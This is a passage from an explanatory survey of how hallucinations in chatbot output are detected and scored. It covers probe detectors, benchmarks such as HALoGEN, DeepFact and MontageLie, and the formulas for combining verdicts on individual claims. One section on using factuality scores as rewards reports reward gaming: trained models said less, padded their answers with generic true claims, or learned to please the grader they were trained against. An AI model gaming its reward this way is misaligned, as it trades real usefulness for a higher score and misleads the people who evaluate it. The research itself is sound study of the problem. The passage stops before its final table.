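Eight of the datasets contain questions, ranging from multiple choice to conversation. The other nine cover answers based on retrieved passages, one-sentence news summaries, maths, science problems, Python programs, calls to software tools, and multiple-choice reading questions in many languages. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote the responses, and Li and colleagues tested every detector on the same responses. GPT-4o-mini compared each response with reference answers and labelled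 it correct, hallucinated or an abstention. Li and colleagues left out the abstentions.

The table gives the AUROC of three detectors for two of the models. SAPLMA and PRISM are probes, which read the model's hidden states, while perplexity uses only token probabilities.

| Task | SAPLMA, Llama-3.1-8B | SAPLMA, Qwen3-8B | PRISM, Llama-3.1-8B | PRISM, Qwen3-8B | Perplexity, Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity, Qwen3-8B |
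|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 81.0% | 80.9% | 82.0% | 73.7% | 76.0% | 66.6% |
| Answers from retrieved passages | 78.0% | 73.4% | 80.2% | 60.3% | 70.8% | 69.0% |
| Summaries | 66.6% | 65.0% | 67.7% | 65.5% | 64.4% | 55.3% |
| Maths | 83.3% | 75.5% | 81.1% | 70.5% | 78.3% | 63.0% |
| Science problems | 69.9% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 74.5% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| Code | 71.2% | 60.1% | 67.8% | 52.1% | 63.8% | 57.8% |
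| Tool use | 93.2% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 80.7% | 83.2% | 78.6% |
| Multilingual reading | 68.2% | 63.5% | 61.4% | 62.5% | 69.2% | 59.9% |

With Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA's AUROC ranges from 66.6% on summaries to 93.2% on tool use. None of the 16 detectors reached 70% on summaries with any of the four models. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) tested recent large models as detectors and found that they did well on answers to questions but much worse on summaries. Their accuracy also varied by language.

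Five different detectors ranked first across the eight tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, and the rankings changed with the model. PRISM was the best detector for Llama's answers from retrieved passages, scoring 80.2%, but it scored only 60.3% for Qwen3-8B's answers. On Qwen's code it scored 52.1%, little better than guessing.

SAPLMA was more dependable. Its average score over all 17 datasets ranked first or second with each of the four models, ranging from 73% to 78%. These averages favour it somewhat, because nearly half the datasets consist of questions, which it handles well. On the seven datasets that Li and colleagues also ran with the larger Llama-3.3-70B, SAPLMA averaged lower with that model (75.7%) than with Llama-3.1-8B (80.9%).

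Among the methods that need only the chatbot's text, the best compared several responses to the same request and averaged 62% to 72%, depending on the model. Asking the model for its confidence averaged 58% to 64%.

### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues labelled whole responses because smaller units are hard to define consistently for prose, code and tool calls. A good score therefore doesn't show that a detector can find which sentence in a newsletter is wrong. Most of the responses are also much shorter than a newsletter. When Llama-3.2-3B answered requests from four of the datasets five more times, the five answers together averaged 224 tokens, so each was about 45 tokens, or one or two sentences.

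The labels are another weakness. GPT-4o-mini assigned them even for programs, where running each dataset's own tests would have been more reliable. It also judged whether each summary was acceptable by comparing it with a reference summary and the article, and mistakes there may partly explain why every detector did poorly on summaries.

The scores for code are especially uncertain. One of the two code datasets, HumanEval, has only 33 test items. For Llama-3.2-3B, SAPLMA's AUROC on them was 77.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. Li and colleagues also used the test labels to decide whether a high or a low score should indicate an error, so an AUROC of 40% becomes 60%. The published HumanEval scores for this model imply that 10 of the 33 items have one label and 23 the other. With that split, random guessing would average about 59% after this adjustment.

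### One method or one trained detector

Li and colleagues split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and fitted the trained detectors separately on each dataset's training examples. The SAPLMA probe that scored 93.2% on tool use is therefore a different classifier from the one that scored 66.6% on summaries. The benchmark tests whether a method works across tasks when retrained for each one. A checker of arbitrary chatbot responses needs a single trained detector that works across tasks, which the benchmark doesn't test.

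Retraining a probe also takes labelled examples, and it can do badly without enough of them. In a smaller run of part of their experiment, Li and colleagues used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, which left no more than 60 for training. SAPLMA's average AUROC was 58.3%, compared with 72.5% on the same datasets in the main experiment. Perplexity, which needs no training, reached 77.3% in the smaller run. These figures are rough, with about 20 test examples per dataset, but they suggest that a probe is a poor choice for a new kind of text until somebody has labelled a fair amount of it.

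MIND, another probe, shows how much training labels can matter. It was designed to learn without labels, but Li and colleagues trained it on labelled responses, and it averaged 74% to 76%. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead trained a version on labels derived from the model's entropy, and it scored close to chance on the two benchmarks where models had written their answers freely.

Even SAPLMA gives very different results in different studies:

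- On TriviaQA questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 91.7%, while Su and colleagues report 60.1%.
- On RAGTruth, Li and colleagues report 78.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 methods there, including SAPLMA, and none did significantly better than guessing.

The RAGTruth studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Li and colleagues had their own models write new responses, which GPT-4o-mini labelled, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu used the benchmark's human labels and mainly a 70-billion-parameter model. They took only 500 examples and kept a fifth for testing. Yet in the same study SAPLMA scored about 91% on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. A method's high score on one task is weak evidence of how well it will do on another, even when the researchers and the code are the same.

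Fewer studies directly test a single trained detector on new tasks, and their results are mixed. Probes have often transferred poorly from one kind of text to another, and the DeBERTa detector trained on HaluEval failed on biomedical claims. But *HalluDial* (2024) trained a judge only on dialogue and found it competitive on HaluEval's questions and more accurate than GPT-3.5-turbo on HaluEval's summaries. A detector can spot many of HaluEval's wrong answers by their length, though, so the result on its questions may be weak evidence of transfer.

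*Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) makes a stronger case for a single detector. It describes one model, trained to mark unsupported spans, that performed well on responses based on either ordinary documents or source code. But this detector always has a source to compare the response with. Finding a mismatch is much the same task whether the source is a news article or a program, so one model could plausibly learn to handle both. Checking an unsourced statement can require a search, a calculation or a test run, and training a model on one of these wouldn't teach it to do the others.

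### A separate verifier for each task

HALoGEN, the benchmark from Ravichander and colleagues, takes the opposite approach. It has 10,923 prompts for nine tasks, and each task has its own way of splitting up a response and its own verifier:

| Task | What the verifier checks | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Python programs | Each imported package, in the Python Package Index | Ignores every other kind of bug |
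| Scientific references | Each title, in the Semantic Scholar index | Passes a real paper that doesn't support the claim |
| Summaries and simplified text | Each fact, against the source text, using GPT-3.5 | Passes an error copied from the source |
| Biographies | Each fact, using FActScore | Depends on what Wikipedia covers |
| Meetings between historical figures | Whether the response denies the meeting | Works only for meetings known to be impossible |

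Ravichander and colleagues checked by hand 100 verdicts per task from the verifiers that rely on a language model's judgement. They agreed with 91% of the verdicts for summaries, 92% for simplified text and 83% for historical meetings. The package check involves no such judgement because it only looks up whether a name is in the index.

HALoGEN also uses two definitions of hallucination, testing responses based on a supplied text for faithfulness and all others for factuality. A checker built this way has to determine which definition applies before choosing a verifier. A single response can need both, for example if a user asks for a summary of an article followed by some background.

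The choice of definition may matter less than it seems for summaries by good models. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 hallucinated statements from the models that summarised best. The model had misread the article in 83 of them and added an outside fact in the other 17, so at most 17 could have been true additions.

Much of the verifiers' reliability comes from control over the prompts. The historical figures never lived at the same time, so any account of their meeting is false. All the numbers in the questions about primes are prime, so "no" is always wrong. Real requests rarely come with such guarantees. A model can also pass a narrow check while doing the task badly. Alpaca 7B, an early open model, invented no packages but often failed to produce a useful program.

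HALoGEN's verifiers would miss two of the four errors in the newsletter about Jupiter, although both are easy to catch with the right tool. The biography verifier might catch the false density if someone gave it Wikipedia's article on Jupiter. The reference verifier should flag *The Banded Giant*, but it might also flag a real popular book, because it searches Semantic Scholar, which indexes academic work. No verifier checks the product of 5.2 and 150 million km, and the faulty function would pass because it has no imports to check.

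### Evidence for choosing a checker by task

A system can choose a verifier for each piece of text or check everything with the same procedure. In *FELM*, an early study relevant to this choice, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected 847 ChatGPT responses about world knowledge, science, maths, reasoning, and writing and recommendations, and had experts mark the wrong segments. They then tested several ways of using a language model to find the errors.

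Different approaches helped in different domains. Giving GPT-4 text from the web pages the experts had used raised its F1 on writing and recommendations from 22% to 52%. On reasoning problems, telling it to think step by step raised its F1 from 52% to 64%. Extracting claims wasn't practical for maths and reasoning, because each step depends on earlier ones and makes little sense alone. The best approach had an overall F1 of only 48%. Current models would do much better, but the problem with extracting claims would remain.

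The writing results are the most relevant to the teacher. These responses were by far the longest, and GPT-4 working from memory found only 13% of the wrong segments in them. It found 44% when given the experts' web pages, but in practice a checker would have to find those pages itself.

*HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) provides better numbers for comparing one detector with several. It tested seven detectors on about 6,500 short statements, answers and summaries, each with documents to check against. The set contains no code or maths. The researchers work for Quotient AI, whose detector came first with 82.1% accuracy, and the next two scored 80.8%.

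The overall scores hide large differences. The table averages the published accuracy over the datasets of each type.

| Detector | Short statements | Answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 90.4% | 77.5% | 69.5% |
| Patronus Lynx 8B | 70.4% | 88.8% | 83.9% |
| Quotient Detections | 87.3% | 82.3% | 72.4% |

MiniCheck and Quotient's detector check a response sentence by sentence, while Lynx evaluates it as a whole. On summaries, the sentence-based detectors caught nearly every hallucination but also rejected many faithful summaries. Emery and colleagues suggest that a sentence loses its meaning when a detector checks it without the surrounding sentences.

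A checker that used MiniCheck for short statements and Lynx for everything else would average 88% accuracy over the three types, compared with 81% for the best single detector in the table. It would still reach about 85% if it chose the wrong detector for one item in five.

This estimate is probably optimistic because the detectors were chosen by their results on the same examples. Emery and colleagues also warn that some detectors may have been trained on parts of the test data. The hallucinated summaries are unusual too, since each is a real summary paired with an unrelated document. A detector that processes the whole summary can pick up the wrong topic, but it may do less well when only one date in a long summary is false.

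### A general procedure or a router

A *router* identifies the kind of text and sends it to a specialised checker. A general procedure, such as FacTool's five steps, handles every kind of text in the same basic way. The two can overlap, because an agent that picks a tool for each claim is also doing some routing.

A router probably improves accuracy when the type of text is clear and an exact check exists. Looking up a package or multiplying two numbers leaves little room for a misjudgement like GPT-4's about Jupiter's density. The HalluMix figures suggest that routing can help even when all the detectors do the same job. But neither HalluMix nor HALoGEN contains responses that mix several kinds of text, so neither tests whether a router can find the boundaries between them, which can fall inside a single sentence.

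A general checker covers more types of error than a router, which can handle only those its designers thought of. HALoGEN's nine tasks, for example, leave out half the newsletter's errors. A general checker can at least try searching for any claim it can put into words, though the search may be a poor way to check it, as when it looks for a web page that gives the result of a multiplication nobody has published. A router should therefore send anything it doesn't recognise to a general checker.

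In Li and colleagues' profiling run, SAPLMA and perplexity each took about 5 seconds for 100 examples, while most methods that generate five extra responses took more than 430 seconds. Looking up a package name also takes little computation, whereas an agent that searches the web can need dozens of model calls for one statement. A router can save money by reserving the agent for claims that simpler checks can't settle, but somebody has to build and maintain every specialised checker. If some of the checkers are probes, they also need newly labelled examples for each task and each model.

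Specialised checks also tend to give the clearest explanations. A teacher can confirm "This package is not in the index" or "5.2 × 150 million is 780 million" in a minute. A search-based checker can show the pages it used, but a probe gives only a number.

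## From verdicts on claims to a judgement on the whole response

After every claim has a verdict, the teacher still has to decide whether to print the newsletter piece. A developer comparing two chatbots needs one score for each response. The common formulas for combining verdicts can rank the same responses in opposite orders, and none of them accounts for errors in how claims relate to each other.

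### Three ways to score a response

Min and colleagues define a response's FActScore as the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source supports. If a response contains n facts and the source supports S of them,

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{S}{n}$$

A model's score is the average score of its responses, excluding refusals. The formula gives every fact the same weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong dose of medicine.

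A response with a single true fact would score 100%. In the FActScore software, Min (2023) therefore penalises responses with fewer than γ facts. The default is γ = 10, roughly the number of facts in two sentences. For these short responses the score becomes

$$\frac{S}{n} \times e^{\,1-\gamma/n}$$

SAFE's developers took a different approach with F1@K, which sets a target of K supported facts. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the same formula with VeriScore's claims in *Only Say What You Know*:

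$$P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad \text{F1@}K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

The score is 0 if S is 0. Recall stops rising once a response has K supported facts.

The strict rule that FacTool uses is simpler: a response passes only if S = n.

The table applies all three, with K = 10, to the newsletter piece and to some alternatives. The newsletter piece has seven claims, three of them true.

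| Response | True claims | FActScore | With length penalty | F1@10 | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newsletter piece | 3 of 7 | 43% | 28% | 35% | Fails |
| The piece with its errors corrected | 7 of 7 | 100% | 65% | 82% | Passes |
| Only the claim about Galileo | 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.01% | 18% | Passes |
| A longer article with one error | 19 of 20 | 95% | 95% | 97% | Fails |

The strict rule ranks the single sentence about Galileo above the longer article, while F1@10 scores the article much higher. Either ranking could be right, depending on how the text will be used. A teacher who will print it unedited may want no errors, while one who plans to correct it would find the article more useful.

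F1@K also depends heavily on K. The corrected piece loses 18 points only because it is short, which is unfair if the teacher asked for a short piece. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims extracted from responses in each data set. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* calls this constant semi-arbitrary and reports the number of supported claims instead.

### How errors accumulate

If each claim has a probability ε of being false, and errors are independent, the probability that a response with n claims contains at least one error is

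$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong (ε = 1%), the chance that a response contains at least one error is 10% with 10 claims, 26% with 30 and 63% with 100. For 90% of 30-claim responses to be free of errors, a model could get no more than about 0.35% of its claims wrong.

Real errors tend to cluster, however. In FacTool's prose test, 24% of the claims were false. If those errors were independent, about 72% of responses of average length would contain at least one, but only 54% of the responses did. Differences in length explain part of this gap.

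One reason errors cluster is that accuracy depends on the subject. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for the rarest. Accuracy also fell towards the end of a biography. They suggest this is because biographies tend to open with widely repeated facts, such as nationality and profession, and because an early mistake can lead to later ones.

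For a given claim error rate, fewer readers encounter an error when the errors are clustered in a few responses. Suppose 100 responses have 30 claims each, and 30 of the 3,000 claims (1%) are false. About 26 responses would contain an error if the errors were independent, but only about six would if the errors came in groups of five.

### When most flags are wrong

The usefulness of a checker's flags depends on how common errors are. Let π be the share of claims that are false, r the share of false claims the checker catches, and f the share of true claims it wrongly flags. The share of its flags that are right is

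$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 15% of true ones, which is close to FacTool's performance on prose with GPT-4. The table compares FacTool's test data, where 24% of claims were false, with text where 4.5% of claims are false, a rate OpenAI has reported.

| Per 1,000 claims | 24% false | 4.5% false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 240 | 45 |
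| False claims caught | 192 | 36 |
| True claims wrongly flagged | 114 | 143 |
| Share of flags that are right | 63% | 20% |

The checker is equally good in both columns, but in the second it flags four true claims for each error it catches. For half its flags to be right at that error rate, it would have to flag fewer than 4% of true claims. Actual results may be worse, because the errors that remain in a better model's text may also be harder to catch.

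False alarms do much more damage under the strict rule, which fails a response if any claim is flagged. If the checker wrongly flags 15% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, a response with 30 true claims has less than a 1% chance of passing (0.85³⁰). Almost every long response would fail, including those with no errors.

An average score holds up better, but false alarms still distort it. The share of claims that this checker accepts is

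$$1 - f - (r - f)\,\pi$$

A model with 76% of its claims true would score 69%, and one with 95.5% true would score 82%. The models stay in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks from 19.5 points to about 13.

Lage and Ostermann (2025) found a similar pattern in *OpenFActScore*, which replaces FActScore's commercial models with open ones. They had several models judge facts that people had already labelled. The best of three chatbots scored 29 points higher than the worst according to the human labels. The gap was 18.5 points when Gemma judged the facts and under 10 when Qwen did.

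They also rescored biographies by ten models. GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1% and 59.9% with the two original versions of the checker and 50.1% with the open version. The ranking of the ten models was nearly the same each time; only GPT-4 and ChatGPT changed places. These scores are therefore good evidence about which of two models is more accurate if the same checker produced both, but a figure such as "73% factual" means little without the name of the checker.

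### True facts about two different people

All these formulas assume that a text made of true claims is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) shows how this assumption can fail. Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from 2023, wrote a biography in which Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football coach of the same name. Wikipedia supports each claim in the biography for one of the two men, so its FActScore is 100%.

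Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. The Hanley biography forms one group, so whichever page D-FActScore picks, the facts about the other man fail the check.

To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that Wikipedia lists for more than one person. They gave each model five Wikipedia passages about a name and asked for a biography. People then scored 100 biographies per model:

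| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. It tended to copy sentences from the passages, which kept each claim accurate, but it rarely separated the people. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the human scores but showed only about half of Llama's drop.

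These models are old, and Chiang and Lee chose names likely to cause confusion, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current chatbots merge people. Claim-by-claim scoring still has this weakness. Careful claim extraction can help if the text gives enough detail. For example, a checker can refute the claim "The swimmer Dick Hanley died in 1970".

Checking claims separately can also miss a false link between two true facts. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's tallest mountain. A splitter that drops "because" leaves two true claims. Magomere and colleagues' splitter is meant to preserve such links, but many other splitters have no step for this.

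### True statements in a misleading order

The order in which a text presents events can also imply a cause that no sentence states. In an example from *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025), Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, even though each event happened.

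Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, each with its source text. GPT-4o-mini listed the events in each summary, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, treating each event as happening after the last. The difficulty depends on the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order:

$$D = \frac{\text{reversed pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

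Five events form ten pairs, and swapping two neighbouring events reverses one of them, so D = 0.1. This is in the hardest of the four levels, where D is 0.05 to 0.15; D is 0.8 to 0.9 in the easiest. People checked 200 of the misleading summaries and found that nearly all had changed the meaning while keeping the events intact.

The table gives the AUROC for telling the correct summaries from the misleading ones.

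| Checker | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85% | 49.65% | 50.45% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.51% | 56.30% | 56.63% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole summary | 68.77% | 58.57% | 64.23% |
| DoveScore | 69.06% | 57.87% | 65.25% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, even when most of the story was in reverse order. This follows from its design, because reordering a list of facts doesn't change how many are true.

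DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It separates events from lasting descriptions, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", and checks both against the source. It then puts the correct events in the order of the source and in the order of the summary, and compares the two. If S_E and S_D are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, α is the share of facts that are events, and D is the share of reversed pairs, then

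$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\,(1 - D) + (1 - \alpha)\, S_D$$

A summary with eight true events, two true descriptions and half its event pairs in the wrong order would score 0.6 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2), compared with 1 on FActScore.

DoveScore beat GPT-4o-mini's single reading of the whole text by only 1 point, and did slightly worse at the hardest level. Its clearer advantage is showing which events are out of order. GPT-4o-mini also ran DoveScore and FActScore in this test, so a current model might do much better with any of these methods. The test supplies the source text, whereas a checker given only a request and a response would first have to find evidence of when each event happened.

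### Contradictions between distant passages

Suppose a longer version of the newsletter said in its opening paragraph that Jupiter is 870 million km from the Sun, and a page later that sunlight takes 43 minutes to get there. Light travels 18 million km a minute, so it would cover 774 million km in that time. At least one of the figures must be wrong, and a reader can work this out without looking up Jupiter's distance. A checker that examines each claim separately may miss the contradiction if its search finds no outside evidence against either one.

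*Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces LHD, a benchmark for errors that depend on distant parts of a text. Language models were prompted to write encyclopaedia-style articles about 300 subjects and to include many interlocking facts. The articles average 644 tokens. Annotators labelled each sentence, and an article counts as hallucinated if at least one of its sentences is.

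Li and colleagues then linked the facts in each article through the people, places and dates they share. In LHD, 60% of the hallucinated facts were, on average, three or more links away from the facts they depended on, compared with 17% in an older set of much shorter texts. Length alone did not produce this difference, since the share rose only to 24% when they lengthened the older set's texts to 587 tokens without asking for interlocking facts.

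Their detector, HRKG-HD, needs no search. It has the model write the article five more times and turns every version into a graph in which each fact is a node. Facts that share a person, place or date are connected, and each node takes in information from its neighbours. The detector then compares matching facts across the six graphs, and a language model separately checks any fact without a match. GCA, an older method that also uses graphs, was the best of the seven alternatives on whole articles and on sentences:

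| F1 on LHD | HRKG-HD | GCA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole articles | 66.1% | 60.8% |
| Sentences | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Errors that depend on distant facts | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| Errors that depend on nearby facts | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| Errors that depend on no other fact | 62.0% | 62.0% |

The detector's advantage is largest in the cases where its design should help most. But Li and colleagues measured distance in the same kind of graph that the detector uses, which may favour the detector. Like SelfCheckGPT, it may miss a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

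Its scores are lower for whole articles than for sentences. The strict rule probably contributes, since one wrongly flagged sentence causes an accurate article to be judged inaccurate.

### What a response leaves out

A reply about a new medicine might describe its benefits accurately but omit a dangerous interaction with another drug the user takes. All its claims would be true, so it would score 100% on FActScore (before any length penalty) and pass the strict rule. F1@K gives every supported fact equal weight, so a reply with ten minor facts scores the same as one with nine minor facts and the warning.

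Removing doubtful claims can make omissions worse. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied one removal method, *conformal filtering*, in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* The method starts with a set of responses whose claims are already labelled true or false. For each response, it finds the lowest confidence threshold that would leave only true claims. With 99 responses and a target of 90%, it sorts the thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 90th. It then deletes every claim that scores at or below that threshold from a new response.

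If the new requests resemble the labelled ones, at least 90% of the filtered responses should contain no false claims. But an empty response counts as a success, because it contains no false claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often left responses with little or no useful content, and that the guarantee failed when the new requests differed from the labelled ones.

They also propose measuring how many responses still contain anything, and whether what remains is enough to answer the request. The second measure comes closer to detecting a harmful omission, but it needs reference material that contains the answer. The teacher has none, so a checker would first have to work out what a good article about Jupiter should include.

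### When the score becomes the target

Developers also use factuality scores as *rewards*, training the model to produce responses with higher scores. The model can then learn to exploit whatever the score doesn't measure. For example, a response with a single true claim has the same precision as one with fifty claims that are all true, and is much easier to get right.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* shows that a model can become more accurate partly by saying less. Chen and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write ten responses to each prompt, then fine-tuned it on the one with the highest precision according to VeriScore. Across six test sets, average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per response fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

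They then continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new responses throughout training and learns from their rewards. If F of a response's T claims are supported, the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu\, B$$

The first term is precision, slightly reduced for short responses. The second rewards detail. The third rewards relevance and general quality, because B is 1 if a language model picks the response over one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise.

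The weight λ determines whether a response with a few safe claims scores higher than a fuller one. Suppose one response makes 10 claims, all true, and another makes 50, of which 45 are true. If B is equal for both and λ = 0.01, the short response scores 0.93 and the long one 0.92. With λ = 0.1, the long response scores higher, at 1.27 against 1.15.

The table shows the average results. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

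| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

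Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the responses this time. The 1 in the denominator may be one reason, since a response with a single true claim earns only 0.5 while one with 50 earns 0.98. Instead, the responses became less relevant. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

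Adding the detail term made this worse. It produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate, because the model padded its responses with true but general statements. The relevance term corrected this. Chen and colleagues used precision and relevance, without the detail term, for their main model. That model made half as many unsupported claims as the original and still made more supported ones. But it averaged nearly 11 unsupported claims per response, so almost all its responses would fail under the strict rule.

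Chen and colleagues used VeriScore both to reward the model during training and to test it afterwards, although different models ran VeriScore in the two stages. The trained model may therefore have learned to write claims that VeriScore tends to accept. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and they did not have people check the results.

Luo and colleagues compared other training targets, using F1@K averaged over five test sets:

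| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 61.5% |
| Decline when likely to be wrong | 30.2% | 24.2% |
| Reward based on VeriScore | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Reward only for responses with no detected error | 65.8% | 68.1% |
| Keep only the reliable parts of the reasoning | 69.1% | 71.8% |

The strict rule worked about as well as VeriScore's graded reward. The last row is Luo and colleagues' own method. It uses VeriScore to rate each step of a model's reasoning, then trains the model to label its steps as reliable or unreliable and base its answer on the reliable ones. The model can then leave out a book it is unsure about and still write about Jupiter.

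Models trained to decline did worst, but F1@K scores a refusal as 0, the same as a response in which every claim is false. A teacher asking for a reading suggestion, for example, would probably prefer a refusal to an invented title.

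## How the checkers themselves are tested

Researchers usually test a checker by comparing its verdicts with labels that people have written. They can check a label on a claim about Jupiter's density against a reference table. They have no equivalent reference for a long report on a specialised subject, and the people who label its claims can be wrong too.

### Experts tested with hidden claims

In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues measured how often experts mislabel claims in AI-written research reports. They recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions on subjects they had published on. An AI research tool produced a report for each question, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The students then judged about 40 sentences per report as supported, inconclusive or contradicted.

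Nearly a quarter of these sentences were hidden tests. Huang and colleagues made most of them by inserting an error into a real sentence. They changed one report's estimate of antibiotic resistance genes in soil from about one per 1,000 bacteria to one per 300. In another sentence, they swapped the author names for two cited studies. The remaining tests were true sentences about narrow facts that the cited source clearly supported.

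The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Working alone, they still judged only 87 of the 143 hidden sentences correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every hidden sentence would have scored 84%, because 120 contained planted errors, though the students didn't know that proportion. Only 23 of the hidden sentences were true, so at least 33 of the students' 56 mistakes were on sentences with planted errors.

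### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues concluded that a benchmark for such reports shouldn't treat its first labels as final. Their procedure, *audit-then-score*, has four steps:

1. A checker judges every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence and reasons.
3. An auditor, who may be a person or another program, compares these reasons with those behind the current label and accepts the change if the new case is stronger.
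4. The benchmark's maintainers update the labels and only then score the checker.

The same students audited three checkers in turn, without knowing how good each one was. The table shows their accuracy on the hidden sentences after each round.

| Round | Checker the students audited | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
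| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

Rereading the sentences alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. In the first audit, the students corrected 32 of the 40 mistakes where the checker was right, and none of the 16 where it was also wrong. They also kept their verdict in 19 of the 23 cases where they had been right and the checker was wrong.

The project took more than 400 hours of expert work. The unaided round took about two-thirds of the experts' time on the test sentences. The audits became quicker as disagreements grew rarer, and the number of sentences that needed an expert's attention fell from 621 in the unaided round to 182 in the last audit.

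### When a checker helps write the answer key

DeepFact-Eval is Huang and colleagues' own checker. It uses the whole report as context, summarises the documents it finds, and generates follow-up questions about details the summaries omit. With GPT-4.1, it was 83.4% accurate on the 621 test sentences. SAFE, which splits text into small facts and checks them against search extracts, was 55.9% accurate with the same model. About 60% of the sentences were supported, so a checker that approved every sentence would have been more accurate than SAFE.

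SAFE's main fault was rejecting supported sentences, of which it accepted only 41%. Short search extracts rarely contain enough to support a technical claim. The scoring rule also puts checkers that split sentences at a disadvantage, because a sentence fails if any of its parts fails. DeepFact-Eval is accurate but expensive, at $1.16 per sentence. Checking related sentences in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

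However, DeepFact-Eval also supplied the verdicts that the students audited in the last two rounds. If a student accepted one of its wrong verdicts, that verdict would count as correct in the benchmark, and any checker that disagreed would be scored as wrong. The labels could gradually come to reflect the evidence that DeepFact-Eval tends to find and accept.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They plan a new expert audit whenever accumulated changes exceed 5% of the benchmark's verdicts, and will keep monitoring accuracy on the hidden sentences. Those sentences are a useful safeguard because the checkers can't change the answers recorded for them. No other checker beat DeepFact-Eval on them, so its lead is probably real, though the 27.5-point figure may overstate it. The risk will grow if, as planned, programs take over most of the auditing.

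A similar bias can arise when researchers use a checker to correct older benchmarks. On SciFact's biomedical claims, DeepFact-Eval agreed with the original label 84.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues reviewed the 29 disagreements and found 12 in which the supplied evidence didn't justify the label. For example, SciFact labels "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as true, but the underlying study had ruled out a link only for common variants of that gene. In ten further cases that experts could settle, they sided with DeepFact-Eval four times and SciFact six times.

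Huang and colleagues estimate from this review that DeepFact-Eval's true accuracy is 94.7%. But reviewing only disagreements can never lower a checker's score, because it leaves out every claim on which the checker and the label are both wrong. Reviewing a sample of the agreements as well would give a fairer estimate.

### OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT conversations

Developers face the same problem when they measure how often their own chatbots are wrong. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report published with the model, OpenAI ran an open-ended detector on responses to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The detector, a language model with web access, extracted the claims from each response and looked for major and minor errors. The table gives the results with browsing switched on.

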